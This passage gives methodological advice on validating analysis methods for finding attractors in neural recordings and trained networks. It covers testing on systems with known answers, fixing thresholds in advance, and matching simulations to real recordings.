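Researchers should first test a method on systems with known answers, because otherwise they can't estimate how often it raises false alarms. If it finds an attractor in a chain that has none, there is little reason to try it on something harder. If it passes, they should then test it on trained networks whose algorithms are unknown. For each confirmed prediction, they should check that a random change of the same size doesn't have the same effect.

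### Moving to real recordings

Researchers should fix their settings and thresholds before analyzing the real recordings. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the analysis until it gives an attractive result, and the error rates from the simulations no longer apply. Such choices matter a great deal in practice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites an influential study in which research groups reached different results from the same brain-imaging data and the same question.

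Researchers should check that their recordings resemble the simulations. If they tested a method on 200 simulated neurons but recorded only 40, they need to repeat the simulations with 40 before they can interpret a negative result. If the real activity drifts more slowly than the simulated activity, the false-alarm rate may be higher than they measured, and they should estimate it again before reporting a discovery.
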